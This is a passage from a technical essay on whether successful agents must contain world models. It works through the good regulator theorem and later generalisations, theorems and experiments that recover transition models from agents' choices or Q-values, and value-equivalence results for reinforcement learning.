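Wentworth first separates what the regulator observes, $X$, from the state of the system, $S$, and changes the goal from low entropy to high expected utility. If two observations lead to the same belief about $S$, the same action is best after both. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function of the belief $P(S \mid X)$. It acts as if it had computed the belief, but it may use a shortcut that gives the same actions.

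To get a model inside the regulator, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator sees $X$, stores a summary $M$ and loses access to $X$. Only then does it receive $Y$, which tells it what task it faces, and it has to act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. Storage is costly, so $M$ must be as small as optimal play allows. The tasks must also be varied enough that whenever two observations lead to different beliefs, at least one task calls for different actions. Under these conditions,

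$$M(x) = M(x') \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(S \mid X = x) = P(S \mid X = x')$$

Suppose a room is either red or blue, with equal probability. An agent takes two independent readings from a colour sensor that is right 80% of the time. Later it chooses between a bet that wins a prize if the room is red and a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability $q$. It learns $q$ only after it has lost the readings.

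| Readings | Probability of red | Best choice if $q = 0.25$ | Best choice if $q = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 0.94 | Bet on red | Bet on red |
| One of each | 0.50 | Bet on red | Take the ticket |
| Blue, blue | 0.06 | Take the ticket | Take the ticket |

If $q$ is always 0.25, the agent only has to remember whether both readings were blue, and the entropy of its memory is 0.92 bits. If $q$ can also be 0.75, the agent has to distinguish three cases, which takes 1.58 bits, because the best pair of choices after mixed readings differs from the best pair in either of the other rows. Remembering the order of the readings would add another 0.32 bits without improving the agent's choices, since red-then-blue and blue-then-red both leave the probability at 0.5.

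The general proof follows the same lines. If two observations give the same belief, every task has the same best action after both, so storing the difference is a waste. If they give different beliefs, the best actions differ for some task, and since the agent bases its actions only on $M$ and $Y$, $M$ has to differ.

The first half of the proof shows that varied tasks and optimal play force the agent to keep at least the belief, and the second half shows that a penalty on storage stops it from keeping more. Standard training doesn't penalize a network for each bit it stores, and recurrent networks retain some of their past input even before training. So only the first half looks plausible for a trained network, which might well remember the order of the readings too. Even the ideal agent keeps only what its range of possible tasks requires.

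$M$ also contains less information than the word "model" suggests. The agent could label its three cases A, B and C, and an outsider could work out what B means only from the agent's bets. With these two tickets, the bets would show only that B stands for a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Another commenter on the post argues that quite different systems can lead to the same best $M$, so $M$ alone doesn't reveal how the system works. In the terms used earlier, $M$ is a state representation, and the theorem doesn't show that the agent has a transition function.

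In a summary in the same thread, a reader applies the scheme to neural networks, with the training data as $X$, the weights as $M$ and a new input as $Y$. Wentworth accepts the general idea but says that matching any particular network to the theorem's structure would take careful work.

### Later generalisations

Wentworth wasn't sure whether the result about beliefs would still hold if the regulator minimised entropy. A regulator that maximises expected utility can find the best action for each observation separately, but one that minimises entropy can't. If two observations are equally likely, and the regulator keeps the room at exactly 20 degrees after one and exactly 25 after the other, the temperature has an entropy of 0 given either observation but 1 bit overall.

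Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, shows that the result does hold. Harwood had earlier written an explanation of the 1970 proof, and the new proof follows its outline. It fixes the policy for every observation except one, where the regulator takes one action with probability $\lambda$ and another with probability $1 - \lambda$. If $A$ and $B$ are the overall outcome distributions that would result from always taking the first or the second action there, the actual distribution is a mixture of the two, and

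$$H(\lambda A + (1-\lambda) B) \geq \lambda H(A) + (1-\lambda) H(B)$$

For a real mixture, the two sides are equal only if $A$ and $B$ are the same. Otherwise at least one of the two pure choices has lower entropy than the mixture, so an optimal regulator doesn't randomise. Similar reasoning applies to two observations that lead to the same belief, so the simplest optimal regulator is again a function of that belief. The proof also allows noise in the outcome. Harwood stresses that the theorem describes the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure. He adds in the comments that it concerns optimal behaviour, not how an agent learns it. An experiment on reward training is about both internal structure and learning, which the theorem doesn't cover.

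Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses program length instead of entropy. The complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a regulator is good if the world's output is simpler with the regulator on than with it off, by a gap of $\Delta$ bits. Ruffini treats the world $W$ and the regulator $R$ as programs, with shorter programs more probable in advance, and shows that after someone observes the regulated output $x$,

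$$P(W, R \mid x) \leq C \cdot 2^{\,I(W:R) - \Delta}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $I(W{:}R)$ is the number of bits that knowing one program saves in describing the other. The upper limit on the pair's probability halves for every bit by which this shared information falls short of the gap. "Always run the air conditioner" is a very short program, so it can share only a few bits with any world, however well it steadies the temperature. If the gap is large, such a pair is therefore improbable under the theorem. But an experimenter who has just built that room already knows that it exists, so the prior probability is no help.

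Control theory has a stricter result, the *internal model principle*. As Ruffini describes it, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a daily temperature swing that follows a sine wave, for instance, the controller would need an oscillator with a period of one day. The principle does require a model inside the controller, but the classical theorem covers only linear systems, and extending it to nonlinear ones takes extra assumptions.

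### Agents with no evident model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He built mobile robots from layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors, and argued that a robot does better to keep checking the world than to maintain a description of it. His title also overstates his position if taken literally. A historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks as saying that people often criticised the paper for advocating no representation at all. He objected to the idea that an agent needs an objective model that tracks every object individually over time. An agent that only remembers a left or right signal has no such model.

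Brooks also wanted AI research to be based on robots. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to him, proposed software environments such as operating systems and databases as test beds, partly because systematic experiments in them are cheaper.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described even simpler agents. One of his imaginary vehicles can find a lamp without any memory. It has two light sensors and two wheels, and each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. If the lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel spins faster and the vehicle turns towards the lamp.

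Randall Beer used simulated evolution to produce an agent that moves sideways beneath falling objects, catching circles and avoiding diamonds. It moves back and forth under an object before catching or avoiding it, and this movement helps it tell the shapes apart. Beer's agent is the less clear-cut of the two cases because its small recurrent network has an internal state, which could contain information about the object even though there is no obvious model.

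Neither agent contradicts what Conant and Ashby proved. The theorem requires only a function, and the vehicle's wheel speeds are a function of its sensor readings. But the vehicle does contradict the paper's title, if "model" has anything like its usual meaning.

### Beliefs attributed from outside

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, try to do justice to both sides. Their agent has an internal state $x$, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. The environment has a state $y$. An observer decides which pairs $(x, y)$ are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set of acceptable pairs is closed, meaning that agent and environment never leave it once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues call this a *regulating set*. The observer can then define the agent's belief in state $x$ as the environment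 states that go with $x$ in that set:

$$B(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \text{ is in the regulating set} \,\}$$

This kind of belief is a list of possible environment states, without probabilities. It updates consistently if the new list always includes every state that the old list, the action and the sensor reading allow. The new list may include other states too, so the agent can forget. Virgo and colleagues prove that the beliefs update consistently exactly when the set is closed. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as an agent that updates beliefs about its environment and acts so that, according to those beliefs, its goal stays satisfied.

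Suppose a street light must be on at night and may be on by day, in a world where day and night alternate at every step. A timer switches the light on and off at alternate steps. Three combinations of light and time of day are acceptable: off by day, on at night and on by day. But if the light is on by day, the timer will turn it off at the next step, when it is night, so only the first two combinations belong to the regulating set. An observer can therefore say that the timer believes it is day when the light is off and night when the light is on. A light that is always on also succeeds, but it has only one internal state, so the observer can only say that it believes it is "day or night".

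Virgo and colleagues make the same contrast between a doorstop, which has a trivial model that never changes, and a detective, whose model changes with every clue. Because a good regulator's model can be trivial, the light-seeking vehicle no longer looks like a counterexample.

The timer's belief also depends on the observer's choices. If the observer decides that the timer's purpose is only to switch at every step, all four pairs of light and daylight become acceptable. All four can then serve as the regulating set, and the timer's belief becomes "day or night" in both states, though nothing in the timer has changed. Virgo and colleagues accept this and hold that the interpretation depends on the observer as much as on the system, although the patterns that make it possible are real properties of the system.

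This largely settles the old dispute, but it gives experimenters little to test. If every successful agent has a model in this sense, no experiment could find a successful agent without one. Experimenters could instead study how much the belief varies with the agent's internal state, but Virgo and colleagues don't yet offer a measure of that. The theorem also doesn't predict whether training would produce the timer or the light that is always on, since both succeed.

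The experimenter can, however, design the environment so that trivial solutions fail. Penalizing electricity use during the day would rule out the light that is always on. In the corridor, the best constant action and the best policy without memory both succeed only half the time, so an agent that always turns correctly must store the signal in its internal state. The theorems of Richens and colleagues, and later theorems in the same line, instead exclude trivial models by requiring the agent to succeed at many goals.

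The theorem doesn't show that a successful corridor agent keeps track of the lamp. It lets agents forget, so the agent can be interpreted as having a belief about the signal that allows either state of the lamp. Beliefs without probabilities are also too coarse for the lamp. After the lamp has had one chance to flip out of sight, such a belief can only be "lit or dark", whatever the agent saw at the start, so it can't capture the difference between 0.756 and 0.244 that the lamp probe is meant to detect. The theorem also covers only deterministic worlds, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random ones isn't straightforward.

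## Theorems that recover a model from an agent's choices

A regulator with a single goal, such as a street light that is always on, can succeed with a trivial model. Richens and colleagues therefore consider agents that succeed at many goals in the same environment. They prove that an observer can calculate the environment's transition function to within a known error by giving such an agent a series of goals and recording its first move for each.

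### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent always sees the true state. The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other, so the maze from the opening example would qualify only if the exit led back inside.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a particular action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential goal* is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its *depth* $n$ is the length of the list. If the agent misses a simple goal that is due at the next step, it fails the whole sequential goal. An either-or goal is met by completing any one of several sequential goals. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. To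 do well, the robot has to weigh the chance of a failed repair against the chance of finding nobody, so its choice gives information about both.

The agent receives a goal and the full history so far, then picks one action without randomising. Its *failure rate* $\delta$ is its largest normalised regret, as defined earlier, over all goals of depth up to $n$, so on each of these goals it must succeed at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible policy. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's design or training.

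### From a choice to a probability

Suppose the floor of the maze is so slippery that going east from the junction leads to the red room half the time and to the blue room otherwise. An experimenter who doesn't know this can find it out from the agent:

1. Fix a number of attempts $N$, say 25, and a threshold $k$, starting at 0.
2. Give the agent an either-or goal. Under both alternatives it has to return to the junction and go east 25 times. One alternative succeeds if it lands in the red room at most $k$ times, and the other if it lands there more than $k$ times. The agent commits itself with its first move, say north for "at most" and south for "more than".
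3. Note the first move, raise $k$ by one and ask again.
4. Find the $k$ at which the agent switches from "more than" to "at most", and divide it by 25.

The experimenter only needs the agent's first move, so the agent never has to make the 25 attempts. The goal has depth $2N + 1 = 51$. The first move counts as one item, and each attempt counts as two because the agent must go east from the junction and then land in the right room.

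The method works because the agent can always get back to the junction eventually. The return trips therefore don't affect its best chance of success, which depends only on how many of the 25 attempts end in the red room. That number follows a binomial distribution. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ can choose an alternative only if that alternative's chance of success is at least 0.9 times the other's.

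| Threshold $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ reds | Chance of more than $k$ reds | Choices open to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 | "More than" |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.65 | "More than" |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 13 | 0.65 | 0.35 | "At most" |

The switch has to come at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52 for a true probability of 0.5.

### How accurate the recovered model is

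For an agent with failure rate $\delta$ on all goals of depth up to $n$, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ of any transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.105 at $n = 51$ and 0.053 at $n = 201$. These values are loose. At depth 51 the estimate can be off by at most 0.02, and at depth 201, which allows 100 attempts, the switch has to come at exactly 50. The bound is loose because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which is crude but works for every $\delta$ below 1. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, a finer analysis gives an error that shrinks like $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

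Even a poor agent reveals a lot if its goals are long enough. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but it still gives a bound of 0.053 at a goal depth of 1,801.

The bound is 0 when $P$ is 0 or 1. If east never leads to the red room, "more than $k$ reds" is impossible, and no agent with $\delta$ below 1 will choose it. Rare events are harder to recover. If east leads to the red room with probability 0.001, the chance of no reds in 100 attempts is about 0.90. At depth 201, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ will then choose "at most" from the start, just as it would if east never led to the red room.

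### Why immediate goals give no bound

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without its choices revealing any transition probability. If an optimal agent has one step to get into the red room and goes east, we learn only that no other action is more likely to lead there. The probabilities could be 0.9 for east and 0.1 for west, or 0.02 for east and 0.01 for west.

Richens and colleagues base their proof on the case where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever those effects are, so optimal choices are compatible with any value of $P$ between 0 and 1.

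In the corridor with the lamp, the experimenter could compare the agent's belief with a known probability $q$ of winning a prize, so a single choice was enough to put a limit on that belief. The theorem's goals concern only the environment itself, whose probabilities are all unknown, so the comparison has to come from repeated attempts. The theorem therefore needs a long horizon partly because of the goals it allows.

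### The experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. Their series of questions was simpler than the one in the proof. They offered each agent a choice between $N$ successes in a row and $k$ failures in a row, and looked for the $k$ at which its preference changed. At that point the two are about equally likely, so $P^N \approx (1-P)^k$, and solving for $P$ gives the probability of success.

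The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities for three of the eleven amounts of experience and three of the ten depth settings.

| Steps of experience | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 50 | Depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions. At every amount of experience and every depth, they failed completely on some goals, so $\delta$ was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. The method still worked. The researchers compared agents by the greatest depth at which each kept its *average* regret to 0.04, and the error fell roughly as the inverse square root of that depth.

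However, the agents were model-based. Each had estimated the transition function from its experience and used that estimate, which the recovery method had no access to, to choose its moves. The remaining error is about what the agents' limited data would produce. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs, each pair comes up about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of 0.032, close to the 0.031 in the table. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model an agent already has, but it isn't evidence that an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

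### Agents that choose at random

The original proof needs an agent that never randomises. Cifuentes removes this condition but has to require $\delta < 0.5$. An agent that tosses a coin for its first move and then pursues the chosen alternative perfectly shows why. It succeeds half the time, whatever $k$ is. Since no policy can succeed with probability above 1, the agent's failure rate on these goals is never above 0.5, yet its first move reveals nothing.

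For $N$ attempts, the new bound is

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this comes to about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.08 at depth 201, compared with 0.105 and 0.053 for agents that don't randomise. Randomising makes an agent's model harder to recover, but the agent still needs one.

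Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent has to master. In the formal language, "at most 12 reds in 25 attempts" is a list of almost 17 million sequences, one for each allowed order of red and blue. The new proof needs only goals with two sequences each, and the error shrinks like $\log n / n$. The experiment with twenty states had already used goals of this narrow type.

### Average regret

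A bound on every goal is a lot to ask, as the experiment showed. Nayebi asks only for low average regret over the threshold goals, and also allows random choices. The proof treats each goal as a bet. If the better alternative succeeds with probability $0.5 + m$, and the agent picks the worse one with probability $w$, its regret on that goal is

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}$$

At $k = 13$ in the table above, the better alternative has a chance of 0.655, so $m = 0.155$. An agent that gets this bet wrong 20% of the time has a regret of about 0.095. Low regret therefore rules out frequent mistakes on clear-cut bets, but not on close ones, where mistakes add almost no regret.

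One version of the resulting bound on the average error is $1.73/\sqrt{N} + 1.5\,\bar\delta$, plus a term that shrinks like $1/N$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one doesn't go to 0 as the goals get longer. Other versions lower one of the coefficients 1.73 and 1.5 by raising the other, but the coefficient of $\bar\delta$ is always above 1.

In environments with many states, the bound guarantees little unless average regret is well below one divided by the number of states. With 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05, and estimating every transition probability as 0 would give an average error of only 0.05. An agent that can navigate the environment can also achieve an average regret of about 0.05 without knowing any of the probabilities. It can always choose "at most", which is the wrong bet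 only when $k$ is below the typical number of successes.

### What kind of causal knowledge this is

The forerunner of these theorems is *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), in which Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. The later theorem considers new goals in an unchanged environment.

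Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changes to an environment takes strictly more knowledge than achieving goals in an unchanged one. Suppose each state records whether a fan is running and whether a flag is fluttering. To achieve any goal about the two, an agent only needs to know how likely each combination is after each action. It doesn't need to know that the fan moves the flag. It does need to know this if someone ties the flag down, because it then has to predict that the fan will keep running.

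The recovered model contains causal information about actions, since it gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes a given action. Nayebi shows that the model generally doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, if the agent went east and slipped into the blue room, the transition function gives the probability of ending up in that room after going west, but not whether the agent would also have slipped on that occasion if it had gone west.

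### When the state is hidden

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about parts of the environment it can't see. Cifuentes extends the recovery theorem to partially observable environments, though Nayebi says the result covers only goals whose achievement is fully observed. According to Nayebi, recovery can fail without further assumptions because environments with different hidden rules may look identical under every goal up to a given depth. Nayebi therefore asks what the agent must remember.

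Suppose an agent in the corridor has to bet at the junction on whether the lamp is lit. The true belief is 0.756 if the lamp started lit and 0.244 if it started dark, so $m = 0.256$ in both cases. By the betting formula, an agent that keeps its regret to 0.1 in each case can make the wrong bet at most 15% of the time. It must then usually bet "lit" after a lit start and "dark" after a dark start, which requires its memory to differ between the two.

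After ten steps, the beliefs are 0.554 and 0.446. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin now has a regret of only 0.097, so it can meet the same standard with no memory of the lamp. How much an agent must remember depends on which bets it faces, how clear-cut they are and how well it has to do.

### P-learning: recovering a model from Q-values

An agent trained by Q-learning provides more information than its first moves. Letcher and colleagues' method, *P-learning*, infers a model of the environment from the agent's Q-values for each training goal, its policy and the reward functions. Q-learning adjusts the Q-values until they satisfy the Bellman equation for the actual environment, whereas P-learning keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts the model until the same equation holds.

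Let going east in the maze lead to the red room with an unknown probability $p$ and otherwise to the blue room, and let the walk back be reliable. One of the agent's goals is to enter the red room, for a reward of 1, and its Q-value for going east is 0.979. Landing in the red room is worth 1. Landing in the blue room is worth 0.793, the discounted value of walking back and trying again. The Bellman equation then reads

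$$0.979 = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0.793$$

which gives $p = 0.9$. If the goal is the exit, both rooms are worth 0.729, and the equation holds for every $p$. A second goal has resolved the value equivalence that the exit alone left in place.

In general, each goal contributes one equation for the unknown probabilities. In a finite environment with random transitions, as many goals as states are enough for almost any choice of rewards, and fewer are enough if each action has only a few possible outcomes. In a deterministic environment, a single goal is enough for almost any rewards. The maze's reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere is an exception because it produces ties. Adding more policies and discount factors does not make up for having too few goals. For any number of states from four up, Letcher and colleagues construct environments that no single goal can identify this way.

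When there are too few equations, P-learning fills the gaps from its starting guess, so part of the recovered model may come from the researchers rather than the agent.

### FourRooms

The clearest test of the counting rules is FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. Letcher and colleagues trained model-free agents on different numbers of goals and recovered a model from each agent. They then used each model to plan for goals the agents had not been trained on, in which entering certain unsafe cells ended the episode without reward.

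| Variant | Movement | Training goals | Reward earned by plans made in the recovered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always as intended | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | As intended half the time, otherwise turned 90 degrees to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | As intended, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

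These agents had no built-in model, so the results are better evidence that model-free training can produce one than the experiment with twenty states was. But the small numbers of goals need some explanation.

In the deterministic variant, the researchers subtracted a different random number between 0 and 1 from the reward of every cell. This removed ties, but it also made accurate Q-values depend on which cell an action leads to, and therefore on the layout.

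In the windy variant, the researchers gave the method the constraint that a move could end only in the current cell or one of its four neighbours. These five probabilities add up to 1, so there are four unknowns, the same as the number of goals.

The teleporting variant did better than the theory guarantees, with 20 goals rather than 68. But most of its moves are deterministic, which probably makes them easier to identify. One of the two test goals also made all four teleporting cells unsafe, so a planner could do well on it without knowing where those cells lead.

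### Reacher and MountainCar

Reacher is a simulated two-joint arm whose state consists of the angle and velocity of each joint. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to bring the fingertip to within 0.2 of one of four points, each a distance of 1 from the base. The model recovered from the agents' Q-values had a normalised squared error of 0.00012, far lower than the Q-values' own error of 0.57.

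This is possible because P-learning depends on how the values of successive states are related. If every Q-value were 20% too low, the relation $Q(s,a) = \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ would still hold wherever there is no immediate reward and would still identify the right next state.

The researchers then trained policies inside the recovered model for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far from the base, a particular pair of joint angles, and a velocity of 2 in both joints. When tested in the real environment, the policies were close to optimal on all three.

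The success on the velocity goal is less surprising for two reasons. Velocity affected reward indirectly, as explained earlier, and the agents may have trained on more than four goal positions. They trained with hindsight experience replay, which usually relabels an episode as if the goal had been a state the agent happened to reach. The extra goals would still have been positions, but they could have covered much more of the arm's range.

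The most direct evidence for a link between competence and world models comes from varying the size of the Q-network. Across 42 sizes, with ten training runs each, the models recovered from agents that earned more reward were more accurate (the rank correlation between reward and model error was −0.98). The better models may not have caused the better performance, since a larger network could improve both.

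In the MountainCar task, an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four target positions and another on four target velocities, then recovered a model of the dynamics from each. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models.

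If the models recovered from two differently trained agents contain the same errors, some of those errors may come from the recovery method. P-learning used the same small network for both agents and initialized it to predict that actions change almost nothing. That prediction is already fairly accurate for a single step in MountainCar, where the car moves at most 0.07 per step on a track 1.8 long. Planning is a stricter test, because a model in which nothing moves is useless for reaching a goal. The model recovered from the position-trained agent produced good plans for three new goals, including a target velocity.

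### A recoverable model and a model in use

None of these results shows that an agent consults a model when it acts. Two agents could make exactly the same choices about the slippery corridor in different ways. One stores the number 0.5 and uses it to calculate the chances for every goal. The other has learned the right first move for each goal separately and stores these moves in a table. The recovery method gives the same transition probability for both because it uses only their policies, which are identical.

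The two agents would respond differently to new training. Suppose the floor changes so that east leads to the red room 70% of the time, and the agents practise only goals with 25 attempts. The agent that calculates can correct its stored number, which will also change its choices for goals with 100 attempts, while the agent with the table will correct only the entries it has practised. An experimenter could test for this difference by training the agents further, but not by querying a policy that has stopped learning.

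The same gap exists for Q-values. A Q-learning agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value and doesn't need to work out which state each action leads to. In the Reacher experiment, P-learning solved for the next states, and a separate planning algorithm used them to reach the target velocity. The original agent never attempted that goal. Its Q-function contained the necessary information, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent could have used it.

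Richens and colleagues suggest getting closer to the agent's point of view by assuming that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, rather than in the real environment. The same method then recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, so it can't be evidence for either.

### How much the goals already demand

The theorem also requires the agent to succeed at a very broad family of goals. The proof uses only the threshold goals for each transition, not all the goals of depth $n$, but even a maze with five places and four actions requires about 10,000 threshold goals at 100 attempts per transition. Each transition probability affects success at some of these goals, so every part of the transition function is relevant to the agent's tasks. The theorem therefore can't show that an agent learns more facts than its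 tasks require.

Richens and colleagues argue that a limited set of simple tasks could force an agent to learn enough to handle any other task in the same environment, at least in principle. For example, a planner with an accurate model of a maze could work out the quickest way to visit two coloured rooms and leave, even if nobody had ever set that goal. The agent itself could do this only if it could plan with what it had learned.

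The argument also applies to each transition separately. If an agent is good at threshold goals about the east corridor, its choices reveal where that corridor leads, but they need not reveal anything about the west corridor. In the lamp corridor, the theorem would apply to an agent that could also reliably achieve goals such as "see the lamp go out at most three times in ten". An agent trained only to follow the signal has never had such a goal, so these proofs don't imply that it knows how often the lamp flips.

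## The claim that reward selects only what pays

An agent trained to follow the signal in the lamp corridor gets no reward for knowing how often the lamp flips. If reward selects only what increases it, we shouldn't expect the agent to know the flip rate, and further training should tend to erase any such knowledge it had.

Reward depends only on what the agent does, so two agents that turn the same way in every episode get the same score, even if one of them also tracks the lamp. To conclude that training removes knowledge of the lamp, one must also show that keeping it hurts performance. The usual explanation is that a network has a limited number of units and weights, and any that it uses for the lamp aren't available for the signal. If the network is barely large enough for its task, a version that doesn't track the lamp will make fewer mistakes at the junction. (Some evolutionary theorists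 argue similarly that natural selection favours useful perception over accurate perception.) In a large network with an easy task, the effect on performance may be close to zero, which makes the argument much weaker.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the capacity argument precise for agents with a built-in model. Suppose the corridor has two lamps, each flipping with probability 0.1, and the model has room to track either the signal or both lamps. It treats whatever it doesn't track as a fresh coin toss at every step. Tracking the signal removes 1 bit of uncertainty per step, while tracking both lamps removes 1.06 bits, or 0.53 for each lamp. A model fitted to best predict the next state will therefore track the lamps, and an agent that plans with it will turn correctly only half the time. With a model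 of the same size that tracks the signal, the agent could play perfectly. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that the best predictor of a given size can get values wrong even when another model of that size gets them exactly right.

This is advice to designers about what to train a model on. Reward training alone may or may not produce the same result as following that advice.

### Models that differ where it doesn't matter

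Grimm and colleagues propose that two models should count as different only if they lead to different results in planning. Let $v$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update for a policy $\pi$ replaces that number with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\; S' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, A)}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

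Repeating this update from any starting function eventually gives the policy's true value function, $v_\pi$. Now take two models, $m$ and $\tilde m$, each consisting of a reward function and a transition function. Given a chosen set $\Pi$ of policies and a chosen set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions, the models are value equivalent if their updates always agree:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

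In a copy of the maze from the opening example, a wall blocks the east corridor, so going east leaves the agent at the junction. The two mazes differ only in this transition, which the best policy never uses because it goes north. If $\Pi$ contains only that policy, the two mazes are value equivalent for every function $v$.

Adding a second policy, which goes east at the junction, distinguishes the open maze from the blocked one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the junction is worth 0.9 under the best policy and each coloured room is worth 0.81. The update for going east is then $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$ in the open maze and $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ in the blocked one.

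Adding policies cannot reveal a swap of the red and blue rooms, because both are worth 0.81. Detecting it requires adding a function to $\mathcal{V}$ that gives the rooms different values, such as the value function for a second goal. An agent can therefore fail to learn a transition either because it never considers taking it or because the possible destinations are worth the same to it.

### How the set of adequate models shrinks

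Adding a policy or a function can rule out models but never brings one back, and the true model always remains. Grimm and colleagues also work out how fast the set shrinks when the rewards are known. In an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the transition function has $(|S|-1)|S||A|$ free numbers. That makes 80 for a maze with five places and four actions. With $m$ policies and $k$ functions, the number that remain free is at most

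$$|S|\,(|S||A| - mk)$$

provided that no function is a weighted sum of the others, and that the same holds for the policies even if the weights may vary from state to state. Four policies and three functions leave at most 40 free numbers in the maze. Four policies and five functions leave none, so only the true model survives. One policy would never be enough, however many functions came with it, because it tests only one action, or one mixture of actions, in each state. The same kind of counting explains why P-learning can need as many goals as there are states.

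This partly reconciles the view with the theorems of Richens and colleagues, which concern agents that must choose well under a vast range of goals. That range brings in many policies and many functions, so only models close to the truth are good enough. An agent with one goal can do well with a much less accurate model.

But value equivalence determines which models are good enough, not which one an agent will learn. The true model is good enough for every agent, including one that only has to reach the exit. Finding that such an agent knew the whole maze would therefore be compatible with the mathematics. It would count against the view that reward selects only useful knowledge, which needs the further premise that surplus knowledge puts an agent at a disadvantage.

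### What value functions alone leave open

The collapse to a single model also depends on allowing arbitrary functions of the state, which an agent may never use. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, consider a weaker requirement, that the model give the right value function for each policy in the set:

$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

In general, many models meet this requirement even if $\Pi$ contains every possible policy. The best policy in any such model is also the best in the real environment, so all of these models are sufficient for planning.

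The open and blocked mazes show how much a model can get wrong. Any policy that always chooses the same action in the same place has the same values in both mazes. If it goes north at the junction, it never uses the east corridor. If it goes anywhere else, it never gets from the junction to the exit, so the junction is worth 0 in both mazes. The 2020 definition separated the mazes with one extra policy, but value functions alone can separate them only if the policy randomises. An agent that goes north or east with equal probability, and walks straight back out of the red room, gets a value of 0.76 in the open maze and 0.82 in the blocked one, where it wastes less time. Grimm and colleagues give a three-state example with the same property.

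They also prove that if part of the state makes no difference to the value of any policy in $\Pi$, a model can give that part arbitrary dynamics. Whether this covers the lamp depends on which policies $\Pi$ contains. Suppose the lamp stays visible and a policy turns left at the junction if it is lit and right if it is dark. After a left signal and a lit start, this policy succeeds with probability 0.756, but a model in which the lamp never flips would predict certain success. An agent would therefore need the flip rate to evaluate every possible policy, but not to evaluate the best policy or any other policy that ignores the lamp.

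These results also assume a single reward function. Each new goal adds value functions of its own and so narrows the set further.

### What MuZero's model predicted

MuZero, a game-playing program, has a model trained on roughly this principle. The model predicts future rewards, future values and the program's own choice of actions, but never the next observation. The 2021 paper by Grimm and colleagues shows that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces an upper limit on how far its model is from proper value equivalence. MuZero can't show whether reward alone would produce a model, because its designers built one in, but it can show what a model comes to contain if only reward and quantities derived from it shape its contents.

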